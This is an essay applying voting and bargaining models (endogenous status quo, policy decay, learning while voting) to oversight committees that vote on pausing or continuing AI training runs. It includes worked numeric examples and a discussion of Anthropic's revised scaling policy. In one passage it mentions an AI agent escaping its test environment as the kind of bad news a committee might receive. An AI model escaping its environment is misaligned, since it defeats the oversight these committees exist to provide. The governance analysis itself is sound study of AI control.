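The model has a proposer and a voter whose support the proposer needs. A policy has a position *x* on a left–right scale and a quality *q*, which is at most zero and falls as the policy decays. The voter's favourite position is 0 and the proposer's is a positive number, say 3. In a simple version of the formulas, the voter's satisfaction is −*x*² + *q* and the proposer's is −(*x* − 3)² + *q*. The proposer makes one offer each period. If the voter refuses, the old policy stays in place with whatever quality it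 has by then.

A policy at position 1 and full quality cannot change, because the proposer only wants to move it up and the voter only wants to move it down. In the standard theory, this gridlock lasts indefinitely. But if quality falls to −3, the voter's satisfaction drops from −1 to −4, and the proposer can offer a repaired policy at position 2, which is also worth −4 to the voter. She accepts, because the model assumes that the voter approves an offer when she is indifferent. If quality then falls by another 5, she will accept position 3, the proposer's preferred position.

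These steps assume that the voter considers only the present offer. In Callander and Martin's full model, both sides look ahead, and policy still moves towards the proposer's favourite position. Decay breaks the gridlock by giving both sides a reason to act, and the proposer gets most of the benefit.

For a committee overseeing a run, this is partly good news. If the danger is growing in a way that every member dislikes, some proposal to deal with it should be able to pass even under a high threshold. But the content of that proposal depends on who writes it. A company could combine better monitoring with permission for a larger run, and members might accept both because continuing the present run without that monitoring would be worse. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2024) extends the idea to parties and finds that decay gives the majority a chance to exploit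 its power over proposals and gives the minority a reason to obstruct.

The speed of decay also matters. In the basic version of the model, both sides see decay as soon as it arrives, and a new law removes it at once. If decay arrives at random and one side learns of it first, offers can fail, letting the damage build up. Sudden crises still get an immediate response, but slow ones are more likely to be left to worsen. A company that runs its own tests will usually know about a new danger before its committee does. OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 looks similar, since it paused work after the attack on Hugging Face but not after the smaller warnings of the month before. That was a management decision, though, and a single case is weak evidence.

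It is also unclear how much of the growing risk in a training run is decay. A model often becomes more dangerous because it is becoming more capable, and the company is paying for that capability. Members who value capability will see a good run with growing risk, while others will see only the danger. To the extent that they disagree, the change is closer to drift, and they have no shared interest that would break the deadlock.

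### Nine members and a rising risk

Suppose nine members each have a limit on the risk they will accept, where risk is the chance of a serious accident during the coming month if the run continues. The most cautious member's limit is 1%, the next is 2%, and so on up to 9%. The estimated risk is close to zero when all nine vote to begin, and it rises by one percentage point a month. Each member wants to halt once it reaches her limit.

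The table gives the risk estimate at which the run halts under each procedure and, assuming each month's risk is independent of the others, the chance that an accident has already happened by then. For example, a run that halts at 4% has gone through months at 1%, 2% and 3%, so the chance is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), or about 6%.

| Votes needed | Stop vote halts at | Chance of an accident by then | Renewal vote halts at | Chance of an accident by then |
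|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 6% | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| 7 | 7% | 19% | 3% | 3% |
| 8 | 8% | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| 9 | 9% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

With six votes needed, a stop vote fails until the member whose limit is 6% joins the five more cautious members. A renewal vote fails as soon as the member whose limit is 4% drops out, because only five members then remain in favour. In general, the two procedures halt the run 2*q* − *n* − 1 percentage points apart. This equals the number of close splits that the default decided in the one-off count, because one member changes sides each month.

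If the threshold rises from five votes to eight, the run halts three months later when a vote is needed to stop it, and three months earlier when a vote is needed to renew it.

The bottom row compares Buchanan and Tullock's rule with Wicksell's. Under a unanimous stop vote, the most tolerant member can keep the run going alone while the other eight want to halt, and by then the most cautious member has been outvoted for eight months. All nine consented to the run at the start. Under a unanimous renewal vote, one member ends the run at 1% even though the other eight want to continue.

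The renewal columns look better partly because the table counts only accidents and leaves out whatever the run would have achieved. If renewal needs eight of the nine votes, the run halts at 2%, even though seven members still think it worth continuing. If those seven are right, the committee has given up something valuable.

The example also depends on the risk continuing to rise, because that eventually brings in the sixth vote to halt. If the estimate rose to 5% and stayed there, five members would want to halt the run, but a stop vote that needs six would never pass. If the estimate were going to fall back to 3% by itself, the renewal vote would have ended the run at 4%, even though six members would soon have accepted it again.

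Both procedures also depend on members agreeing about the size of the risk. Suppose the three members whose limits are 4%, 5% and 6% think the official estimate is two percentage points too high. They will vote as if their limits were 6%, 7% and 8%. With six votes needed, the stop vote then halts the run at an official 7% instead of 6%, and the renewal vote halts it at 6% instead of 4%. The renewal vote's halting point rises more here because one of the doubters is the member whose refusal would otherwise have ended the run. Whoever produces the estimate, or can cast doubt on it, has a good deal of influence under either procedure.

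The estimate may also be out of date. If test results reach the committee two months late, the actual risk is 8% when a run halts at an estimated 6%.

The members in the example attend every meeting and vote according to that month's risk. Real members can look ahead, and one who expects a halt to be hard to reverse may vote against it even when the estimated risk has passed her limit.

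## Why would members who want a pause today vote against it?

A committee member may want a run to pause this month and still vote against the pause because she is worried about next month's vote. If a pause lasts until enough members agree to lift it, it becomes the new default, and members who like it can refuse to restart the run later. Economists call a default that depends on the previous decision an endogenous status quo. Most legislation has one, since a law usually stays in force until another replaces it.

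### Programmes that continue until somebody changes them

Romer and Rosenthal modelled a school superintendent who makes a single offer. In *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996), the political economist David Baron modelled repeated votes. In each session, a randomly selected member of a legislature proposes a size for a public programme, and the legislature accepts or rejects it by majority vote. If it rejects the proposal, the programme stays as it was. The result of each vote becomes the fall-back for the next session. Baron found that the programme moves over time towards the size that the median member wants, whoever makes the early proposals.

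A simplified version shows why. Suppose the members of the earlier committee of nine, whose ideals run from 10 to 90, think only about the current session. If the programme stands at 20, the member who wants 90 can raise it to 80, and the next proposer might bring it back to 20. But once the member whose ideal is 60 wins approval for 60, nothing outside the range from 40 to 60 can pass again. That range can only shrink, and it narrows to 50 once the median member gets to propose. Baron's members look ahead, which gives them a further reason for moderation, because an extreme programme lets an opponent move it just as far to the other side of the median.

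This result is reassuring, but it depends on two conditions that may not hold for a committee overseeing a training run. First, Baron's members want the same thing in every session, whereas a test result can change what committee members want overnight. Second, Baron assumes majority rule, which gives the median member the deciding vote whether the programme is growing or shrinking. If pausing and restarting each take six votes out of nine, the deciding vote on pausing belongs to a different member from the deciding vote on restarting.

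### Two blocs and one pause

In this example with made-up numbers, a committee has two blocs, A and B, and both must consent to any change. A training run is underway. Each bloc values a month of pausing relative to a month of running, which counts as zero. Pausing now is worth +4 to A and +1 to B, so both would rather pause this month.

By next month, further tests will have either confirmed or dispelled the concern that prompted the discussion, with an even chance of each. If they dispel it, another month's pause is worth +1 to A, which is still a little nervous, and −6 to B. If they confirm it, the pause is worth +6 to A and +2 to B. The example ends after that month.

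| | Pause until both agree to lift it | No pause now | Pause that lapses after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| This month | A +4, B +1 | A 0, B 0 | A +4, B +1 |
| Next month, concern clears | A refuses to restart: A +1, B −6 | B refuses to pause: A 0, B 0 | B refuses to extend: A 0, B 0 |
| Next month, concern confirmed | Both keep the pause: A +6, B +2 | Both agree to pause: A +6, B +2 | Both agree to pause again: A +6, B +2 |
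| Expected total | A +7.5, B −1 | A +3, B +1 | A +7, B +2 |

If the pause lasts until both blocs agree to lift it, B expects −1 from pausing and +1 from refusing, so it refuses a pause that both blocs want today. If the pause lapses by itself, B expects +2 and agrees. A would slightly prefer the open-ended pause, but B would refuse it, and accepting a time limit raises A's total from 3 to 7.

The bottom row depends only on what happens if the concern is a false alarm, because if the tests confirm it, there will be a pause next month whatever the blocs do now. So B is weighing a gain of 1 today against a loss of 6 if the concern is a false alarm and A then blocks the restart. It will agree to an open-ended pause only if it thinks the chance of that loss is below one in six. The more likely a false alarm is, the less willing B is to stop for a month to find out, even though it would gain from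 the month itself.

An outsider who saw only the vote would conclude that B did not care about the risk. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* similarly argues that the voting records of legislators in Congress may not reflect what they think of a policy.

The cautious bloc, A, can also vote against a restart it wants. Suppose a pause is already in place, and count a month of pausing as zero. Restarting now is worth +1 to A and +4 to B this month. Next month there is an even chance that a new concern arises, which makes running worth −6 to A and +1 to B, or that the model looks safe, which makes running worth +2 to A and +6 to B. If a restarted run continues until both agree to halt it, A expects −1 from restarting and +1 from refusing. A therefore refuses, because B would not agree to halt the run if a concern arose. If permission to train instead lapses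 after a month unless both renew it, A expects +2 from restarting and agrees.

Expiry helps whether the run resumes or halts by default. B can safely vote for a pause, and A for a restart, because neither vote changes next month's default.

### The general model

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, showed that this behaviour does not depend on particular numbers. In their leading example, fiscal conservatives may favour a temporary increase in public spending during a recession and still oppose it, because they expect liberals to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. Liberals may likewise refuse cuts in a boom because they expect conservatives to veto an increase in the next recession.

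In Dziuda and Loeper's (2011) draft, the model has two players and two policies, which could be running and pausing. In each period, every player has a number *θ* that measures how much she favours running. She gets *θ* if the run goes on and −*θ* if it pauses, so a negative *θ* means she would rather pause. Each player's *θ* is redrawn at random every period to represent changing circumstances. Both players then vote, and the policy changes only if both vote for the change. The outcome determines their payoffs for that period and becomes the default in the next. Each player values next period's payoffs at a fraction *δ* of this period's, so a *δ* close to 1 means she is patient.

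Dziuda and Loeper assume that each player votes as if her vote will decide the matter, which rules out equilibria in which both vote for the status quo out of habit. She prefers to run this period if

*θ* + *δV*(run) > −*θ* + *δV*(pause),

where *V*(run) and *V*(pause) are what she expects from the future if the next default is running or pausing. Rearranging, she votes to run when *θ* is above a cutoff

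*c* = (*δ*/2) × (*V*(pause) − *V*(run)).

If today's vote did not affect the next default, the cutoff would be zero and each player would vote for what she wanted now. A player who would rather start the next period with a pause in place has a positive cutoff, so she votes against running in some periods when she would like the run to continue.

The default affects the outcome only when the votes conflict, because two players who vote the same way get what they voted for. So a player's cutoff depends on what she expects to want when they disagree, not on her average preference. Suppose one player is always at least slightly keener on running than the other. Whenever they disagree, she is the one who wants to run. She therefore favors running as the default and her colleague favors pausing, even if both prefer running most of the time.

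In the 2011 draft's numerical example, the average *θ* is 1 for one player and 0.01 for the other, so both favour running on average. Both values move up and down together with the same random shock. The players' preferences conflict in about a third of periods, but with *δ* at 0.95 their votes conflict in more than three quarters. When the second player's average drops to −0.1, their preferences conflict in about two fifths of periods and their votes in more than nine tenths.

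The effect is so large because each player's caution makes the other more cautious. If both voted sincerely, they would still sometimes disagree, so each would gain by shading her votes slightly towards the default she prefers. This shading makes disagreement more common, so defaults last longer and it matters more which one is in place. Each player therefore shades her votes further.

In Dziuda and Loeper (2010), an earlier draft, the game ends after a known number of periods. Members vote sincerely in the last period because there is no later vote to affect. If we work backwards using the numbers from the 2011 example, votes conflict 34% of the time in the last period, 43% in the period before it, 49% in the one before that, and 58% when four periods are still to come. This suggests that members will vote more sincerely as a training run nears its end, if the pause covers only that run.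 If the pause would also cover the developer's later runs, members always have another vote to consider.

### Why similar members can be stuck for good

Dziuda and Loeper found that two sufficiently patient players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock, in which neither ever agrees to a change.

Suppose each bloc expects the other to refuse every change that would give up its favourite default. If B lets one pause through, A will never lift it. Running is worth only 0.01 a period more to B than pausing on average, so B would lose an average of 0.01 in every later period. If B counts each period 99% as heavily as the one before it, those losses add up to about 1. B will refuse any pause that is worth less than that today, a threshold a hundred times the average difference. If B counts each period at 99.9% of the last, the threshold is about 10. If A slightly prefers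 pausing on average, the same calculation gives it a reason to refuse every restart, so each bloc's refusals justify the other's.

This sort of patience can come from frequent meetings rather than from members' character. A committee that meets every week will give next week's payoffs nearly the same weight as this week's.

Gridlock isn't inevitable, because the model can have several equilibria: a player who expects her colleague to be flexible has less reason to be stubborn. If one player always favours running more than the other does, the equilibrium with the least shading is best for both. Two blocs that trust each other may therefore do well under rules that would paralyse blocs with the same preferences but less trust.

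### In a committee of nine

The two-player model also applies to some larger committees. Dziuda and Loeper show that if the members always line up in the same order, from most to least cautious, the committee behaves like the two members whose votes are decisive, one for each direction of change.

In the previous section's example, nine members would accept monthly accident risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 9%. If any change needs six votes, halting the run requires the vote of the member with the 6% limit, and restarting it requires the vote of the member with the 4% limit. Suppose the estimated risk reaches 6%. The member with the 6% limit knows that if the risk later falls to 5%, she will want to restart and the member with the 4% limit will refuse. She may therefore let the run continue at 6%, so that under the stop vote it halts even later than the earlier table showed. If everybody knew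 that the risk could only rise, she would not expect to want a restart and would vote to halt at 6%.

With an eight-vote threshold, the decisive members are those with limits of 8% and 2%. They disagree more often than the pair at 6% and 4%, so each has more reason to protect her default. A higher threshold therefore makes change harder both by requiring more votes and by changing how the decisive members vote. Under simple majority rule, the member with a 5% limit decides in both directions. She can undo her own decision at any time, so she has no reason to vote against what she wants today.

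A renewal vote has the same advantage. If the run halts every month unless six members renew it, the member whose limit is 4% has the deciding vote each time, and next month's default will be a halt however she votes now.

Rules that make pausing easier than restarting can lead to less pausing when each period's decision becomes the default for the next. Dziuda and Loeper give an example with three members, which can be applied to a training run. Two votes are enough to pause, and restarting takes all three. Under simple majority rule, the run would be going 69% of the time. If members voted for what they wanted in each period, requiring all three votes to restart would cut this to 55%. But the middle member, whose vote decides whether to pause, knows that the most cautious member could then block a restart, so she almost never votes for a pause, even when she wants one. Over the long term,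 the run is going 99.96% of the time.

That figure applies to one set of preferences and to a very long run. Almost no change passes in either direction, so a committee that began with a pause would stay paused for many periods. Still, the rule doesn't do what its designers would have wanted. Dziuda and Loeper suspect that a rule in the US Senate has a similar effect. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass a budget provision that raises the deficit but only a simple majority to pass one that lowers it, so senators who might want to spend more later have a reason to oppose cuts now.

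### When an inherited default works better

Dziuda and Loeper conclude that a group usually does better with a default set in advance than with an inherited one. Setting the default in advance removes the shading, and they prove that some such default always gives the players at least as much in total, provided it can vary with circumstances. A single default for all circumstances can do worse than an inherited one. This may happen when conditions rarely change, because the players will usually have agreed on the policy that suits the present conditions and can leave it in place. In their examples, the inherited default's advantage is small. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) extends their analysis to the theory of lawmaking.

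Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan are more favourable to inherited defaults in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014). In the US federal budget, mandatory spending on programmes such as Medicare continues until Congress changes the law, whereas discretionary spending falls to zero unless Congress approves it again. In their model, two parties divide a budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. The parties spend more on the public good when last year's level is the fall-back. Both parties expect to be better off this way if they are patient, if power often changes hands, and if they value the public good to a similar degree. A party that may soon be out of power gains from a fall-back that its opponents can't remove alone.

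Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Two players divide a fixed sum in each period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand, for example by announcing it so publicly that backing down would be humiliating. If the demands are incompatible, nobody gets anything that period, and if both players stay flexible, they get a default division. When an outside process sets the default, players commit only to demanding the whole sum, because a moderate agreement brings them no later benefit. When the default is the last division, there are equilibria in which patient players split the sum evenly almost all the time. If the last division was fair, a player who stays flexible risks letting the other take the whole sum and make that the new default. In these equilibria both usually commit to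 half, so a player who demands everything will probably cause a conflict and get nothing that period. Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and his players' preferences never change.

In the models that favour inherited defaults, the players bargain over money or something they all value, but in Dziuda and Loeper's model a player may come to want the opposite of what she voted for. Safeguards such as monitoring seem closer to Bowen, Chen and Eraslan's public good, since every member wants some, and a committee might reasonably keep them in force until it votes to remove them. A pause is closer to Dziuda and Loeper's case, because one bloc may want to end it quickly when the evidence changes. That bloc will hesitate to vote for a pause it can't end.

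An awkward pause can also be easier to agree on than a well-designed one. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) extends the Dziuda and Loeper model to a choice of policy instruments. Legislators may favor a wasteful instrument because it is wasteful, and using it can leave all of them better off. In the two-bloc example, suppose the blocs can't use a time limit but can choose a clumsy pause that also shuts down work A cares about. Each month, it is worth 2 less to A and half a point less to B than an ordinary pause. If the concern clears, A will also want the pause to end, so B no longer fears being stuck. If the tests confirm the concern, the blocs can switch to an ordinary pause. B expects +1.5 from starting with the clumsy pause and A expects +5, so both prefer it to having no pause now. Both would do even better with a pause that lapses by itself.

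### A laboratory test

Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, used human players to test a model with an inherited default. Three players divide a fixed sum in every round, and one of them has a veto. A computer picks one player's proposal at random, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player vote for it. Otherwise everyone gets the same amount as in the last round. In theory, the veto player's share gradually grows until he has almost everything, because he never has to accept a division that leaves him worse off. The other players demand compensation for weakening their future position, and they demand more if they are patient, which slows the veto player's gains.

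The subjects were 96 students at the University of California San Diego, who took part in eight sessions and divided 60 tokens, worth two dollars, in each round. A die roll after each round determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was three in four in half of the sessions, to imitate patient committees, and one in two in the others, to imitate impatient ones. The students changed partners between games, so the experiment produced 480 committees.

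The results matched much of the theory. Once the veto player had at least two thirds of the tokens, he kept them in the next round 98% of the time in the patient committees and 97% in the impatient ones. His share grew more slowly in the patient committees. Veto players' successful proposals typically gave their partners about 9 more tokens than the status quo did in patient committees, and about 6 more in impatient ones. The theory predicts this kind of compensation for a worse future default.

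The main surprise was how long fair divisions lasted. In theory, a roughly equal split should collapse as soon as somebody makes a new proposal, but in the experiment such splits survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones. Splits that gave most of the tokens to the two players without a veto also survived more often in patient committees (67%) than in impatient ones (29%).

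The results suggest that people consider the next default when they vote, and that defaults persist more among people who expect to keep meeting. But the results are weak evidence about pauses, because the students were dividing money and wanted the same thing in every round. None of them faced B's choice between a policy she wants now and a default she may regret, so the experiment doesn't test Dziuda and Loeper's main prediction.

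### Uncertainty, payments and half-measures

In the two-bloc example, B knows exactly what A will want next month, whereas a real bloc would have to guess. If B thinks A might agree to restart once the concern clears, it will accept an open-ended pause as long as the chance of a refusal is below one in three. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, what players know about each other's current preferences doesn't matter, because each player's cutoff depends on what she expects in the future. A cautious bloc that has promptly agreed to restart in the past should find it easier to get the next pause.

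The example also leaves out payments. If the concern clears, a restart makes B better off by 6 and A worse off by only 1, so B could buy A's consent. If B expects the price to be below 2, it will agree to the open-ended pause. But A could demand anything up to 6, which is Barry's offensive veto, and at a price close to 6 the pause is no better for B than it was without payments. B could instead ask A to pay in advance for its agreement to the pause. Compared with no pause, an open-ended pause makes A better off by 4.5 and B worse off by only 2. Committee members can't usually pay one another, although they might trade votes on other matters.

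Dziuda and Loeper's players can't compromise because they have only two policies to choose from. A real committee might slow a run or remove its riskiest tasks, as Anthropic did with some of its training environments in August 2026. Members who can propose half-measures may find one that nobody is afraid of being stuck with. But they must then settle who writes the proposals, a question that doesn't arise when there are only two policies.

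The model also assumes that today's policy doesn't affect what the players will want tomorrow. In a training run, today's policy does affect this, because the committee learns different things about the AI by continuing than by pausing.

### Promises that a later vote can break

A could try to reassure B by promising to restart the run if the concern clears. If B believes the promise, it expects +2 from the pause, the same as from a pause that lapses. But once the concern clears, A will gain 1 by breaking the promise. Both blocs would be better off if A could bind itself to keep it.

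In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) asked when a group can agree on a binding promise of this kind. In their first example, a legislature made up of three equal-sized groups, X, Y and Z, decides by majority vote whether to pass a moderate reform. If it does, a more radical version may become feasible, and the legislature will then vote on whether to go further. The payoffs are as follows.

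| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate reform | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Radical reform | −2 | 3 | 1 |

If the radical version becomes feasible, Y and Z will vote for it. Suppose the chance that it becomes feasible is one half. Passing the moderate reform is then worth −0.5 to X, 2.5 to Y and −0.5 to Z on average, so X and Z vote it down, even though X and Y would both have liked the moderate reform by itself.

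A binding promise to stop at the moderate version does not solve the problem, because every plan loses to some other plan even if everybody is sure that the legislature will keep its promises. X and Y both prefer that promise to no reform. But Y and Z both prefer passing the reform and leaving the radical option open, which gives Y 2.5 instead of 2 and Z −0.5 instead of −2. X and Z, in turn, would both be better off with no reform at all.

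Roessler and his co-authors prove that this happens in general under a condition they call power consistency. It holds if the same people can choose a plan's next step both when the time comes and when the group is deciding which plan to adopt. In that case, whenever some commitment would beat the outcome without one, the votes over commitments form a cycle.

Blocs A and B would both rather have a pause that expires than no pause. But if A can still block a restart while they are deciding what to commit to, it will hold out for an open-ended pause, which A likes best and B likes less than no pause. They can agree to a pause only if A gives up its veto over the restart before the pause begins. An expiry date does this by making a restart the default. When the month ends, training can resume without A's consent, and A needs B's consent to extend the pause.

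*Collective Commitment* also describes solutions that don't require taking power away from anyone. A group can consider only plans that treat similar members alike, or its members can judge plans as though they didn't know which member they would be. The second approach is similar to Buchanan and Tullock's example of a resident who chooses her community's voting rule before she knows which side she will be on. A committee can more easily agree on how long pauses should last if it decides before its first training run, when members can't yet tell who will want to stop it, than if it decides after a worrying test result.

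A committee may be able to change a pause's expiry date. In the committee of nine, the member whose limit is 6% is willing to vote for a temporary pause if extending it takes six votes, because any extension will then need her vote. If five votes are enough, her more cautious colleagues can extend the pause without her, so she has the same reason to vote against it as before.

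## When is continuing the better default?

The committee's problems so far have mostly come from runs that continue after they should have stopped. But a halt can also be a mistake, and members who regret one may lack the votes to undo it. People who want a run to continue unless enough members vote to stop it usually cite learning, competition or the harm from delay.

### Learning by running

People can learn some facts about a system only by running it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) models a group in this position. At every moment, its members choose between a safe action, which pays each of them *s*, and a risky one, which pays only some of them. These winners are paid at random times and receive *g* on average, which is more than *s*. Nobody knows beforehand who the winners are. A member's first payout from the risky action shows the whole group that this member is a winner,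 and a member who keeps receiving nothing gradually grows more pessimistic about being one. Nobody learns anything from the safe action, so a group that switches to it never has a reason to switch back.

Suppose *s* is 1 and *g* is 2. A member who cared only about today would choose the risky action only if she had at least an even chance of being a winner. If she controlled the decision and looked ahead, she would accept worse odds, because she could continue if a payout came and stop if none did. If the risky action showed results almost immediately, she would try it at almost any odds.

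Sharing control makes the trial less attractive. Suppose nine members decide by simple majority. Four already know they are winners, and each of the other five has a chance *p* of being one. The next payout to any of the five gives the winners a fifth vote, and they will then keep the risky action for good. An unsure member has a one-in-five chance of being that next winner and gaining 1 in every period. She has a four-in-five chance of being left with an action worth 2*p* to her instead of 1. The gain and loss balance when 4 × (1 − 2*p*) = 1, or *p* = 3/8. So even if results come almost at once, the five will vote to stop when *p* falls to 37.5%, although any of them would continue if she were deciding alone.

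Strulovici calls this danger the loser trap. The opposite danger is winner frustration, where a member discovers that the risky action suits her but the others vote to abandon it. Both make a trial worth less to each member than if she alone decided when to stop. He proves that a group using majority rule stops sooner than would maximize total welfare. Unsure members also ignore what the known winners would lose from stopping, which makes the group stop even sooner. In a very large group, no member has real influence over later votes, so members behave as though there were nothing to learn.

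Strulovici's results on voting rules don't support making a run hard to stop in general. If stopping takes a unanimous vote, winner frustration disappears, but the loser trap is as bad as it can be. If continuing takes a unanimous vote, nobody can fall into the trap, but a win is worth less because one loser can end the trial. In his three-member example, where the risky action pays winners far more than the safe one, unsure members give up sooner under unanimity than under majority rule. He also proves that no fixed threshold is always best, since for any two thresholds, each does better than the other under some conditions.

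A threshold for continuing that rises over time does work in his model. If the risky action is worth keeping, more winners should appear as time passes, so it is reasonable to require more votes. The group has to commit to the schedule of thresholds at the start, because if members choose each new threshold as they go, whoever is in control at the time will choose one that suits her own side.

People may not behave as the model predicts. *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study based on similar theory, compared majority rule with the rule that was best in theory, which barred any vote partway through the trial. Groups did better under majority rule. This is a reason to doubt that a committee should commit in advance to letting a run finish, even where the theory recommends it.

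### Where the learning argument breaks down

In Strulovici's main model, all news is good. In a training run, the news that matters to an oversight committee is mostly bad, such as an agent escaping its test environment. Strulovici also considers a version in which the risky action gives steady benefits and news arrives as catastrophes. Members then grow more confident the longer no catastrophe happens. They may refuse a trial that was worth starting. But once it is underway, the members who have not been hurt may continue it for longer than total welfare justifies, because they ignore the harm to those who have.

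He also assumes that one member's luck has nothing to do with another's, but a serious accident in a training run would probably hurt all nine members. When members' fortunes are perfectly aligned, he notes, a joint vote produces the right amount of experimentation, because no member can be trapped or frustrated by the others. The loser trap therefore matters most on a committee whose members gain from different things, for instance if some represent the company's investors and others the public.

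Halting a run also doesn't end learning the way the safe action does, because the engineers can keep testing the checkpoint for as long as they like. Halting gives up only what further training would have revealed, such as habits the model had not yet picked up. The committee should therefore compare what it would learn by continuing with what it would learn by testing the checkpoint, rather than assume that halting teaches it nothing.

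The most serious problem is that a trial is valuable because one can stop it. In Strulovici's model, losers get nothing during the trial and go back to receiving *s* when it ends. Suppose that another month of training will settle whether a run is safe. There is a 95% chance that it is, in which case the committee gains 10 compared with halting now. If the danger would show up as a failed test with a loss of 20, the month's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If it would show up as an accident with a loss of 1,000, the expected value is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. The committee learns the same fact in both cases, but in the second it learns it from the accident. Strulovici left irreversible choices to later work, giving experiments with gas emissions as an example.

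### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, studied a group that can launch a project now or wait and vote again. In the basic version, the group cannot undo a launch. The project runs for two periods if the group launches it now and for one if it launches after waiting. In each period, the project costs every member *c* and is worth either 1 or 0 to each member, with equal probability. Each member knows the project's value to her today but not tomorrow. Unlike Strulovici's members, she will learn tomorrow's value whether or not the group launches now.

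The table applies their formulas to a committee of nine. It shows what one member expects in total from launching now and from waiting, depending on how many votes a launch needs.

| | Launch now | Wait (five votes needed) | Wait (six votes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly project (*c* = 0.77), member who benefits today | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Cheap project (*c* = 0.15), member who doesn't benefit today | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

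The member in the top row expects to lose from the costly project. Under simple majority she votes for it anyway, because her colleagues may well launch it tomorrow, when she might get nothing from it, and she would rather have today's benefit. If a launch takes six votes, she votes to wait, because a launch tomorrow is less likely. In the bottom row the higher threshold has the opposite effect. Under simple majority the member votes against a good project in the hope of a better moment to launch it. If a launch takes six votes, she accepts the project now, because that moment may not come.

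Messner and Polborn prove that if *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold lies between about 64% and two thirds, which means six votes in a group of nine. Simple majority would be best if the group had to decide once and for all in the first period, but when the group can wait, it is the worst rule, behind even unanimity. In groups of more than five, members do better on average with a single final vote under simple majority than with the option to wait, even under the best threshold.

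The high threshold protects waiting because launching can't be reversed. Applied to a training run, the result supports requiring six votes to continue if continuing risks something permanent. It supports requiring six votes to halt if halting is the irreversible step, perhaps because the team would disperse or the chips would go to another project for good. People on both sides of such a vote are likely to claim that the other side's choice is the irreversible one.

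An extension of their model gives more direct support to letting an approved run continue. In this version, the group may be able to reverse a launch in the second period, with as many votes as the launch required. This is like requiring a supermajority to stop a run. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold is still high, between about 64% and 75%. In a large group, a supermajority rule makes the first decision hard to reverse, so members consider whether the project will be good for them over both periods. Under simple majority, they vote on their current preferences because they can always change course. When reversal is almost always possible, the supermajority rule is worth about 0.19 to each member on average, and simple majority is worth almost nothing.

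Members in Dziuda and Loeper's model, who also knew that decisions would stick, responded by blocking changes they wanted. The two models differ partly because Messner and Polborn's ends after the second period, so members have only one later vote to worry about. Messner and Polborn also keep *c* the same in both periods and never more than 1, so nobody can discover in the second period that the project has become ten times as dangerous. If everybody could see that this had happened, six votes to stop would be easy to find. The rule would fail if the evidence was alarming but not clear enough to persuade the sixth member.

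Messner and Polborn mention that voters who wait may learn some things from places that have already gone ahead. A halted AI project could likewise learn from rivals who keep training, although it would also be exposed to their accidents.

### Rivals who keep training

One developer's halt can reduce the risk of an accident even if other developers carry on. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident this month. The chance of at least one accident is 3.9%. If one developer halts, it falls to 3.0%, which is almost as large a reduction as if that developer had been the only one. Competition is a good reason to continue only if halting would make the other runs more dangerous or give more influence to developers who take less care.

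Anthropic made this stronger argument when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach. Anthropic explained that the old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argued that if one company paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

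The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do, and version 3.4 of the policy, from July, still lists that appendix. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

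In effect, Anthropic changed its default. The old policy called for training to stop if a model was dangerous enough and the safeguards were not ready. Now training continues unless the company's leaders agree to pause it. In April, in the notes to version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it.

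The old default was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post's writer, an Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the change, conceded that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. One commenter quoted an earlier promise to delay development if necessary, and thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless others are not delaying".

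The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among the justifications for the change. Any automatic halt has this weakness if the people who want to continue also decide whether its conditions are met. That is a reason to have somebody else make the assessment, but it doesn't show that continuing is safer. Anthropic itself recommends in version 3.0 that third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

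How long a company can halt without losing its place depends on its lead. If a developer is six months ahead of a rival that is advancing at the same speed, it can stop for almost six months and still be in front. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. A company that is level with its closest rival can't halt without falling behind. If a company uses up its lead on an early scare, it will not have it later, when the models are more dangerous. Outsiders can estimate leads only roughly, because rankings cover released models and companies hold some models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

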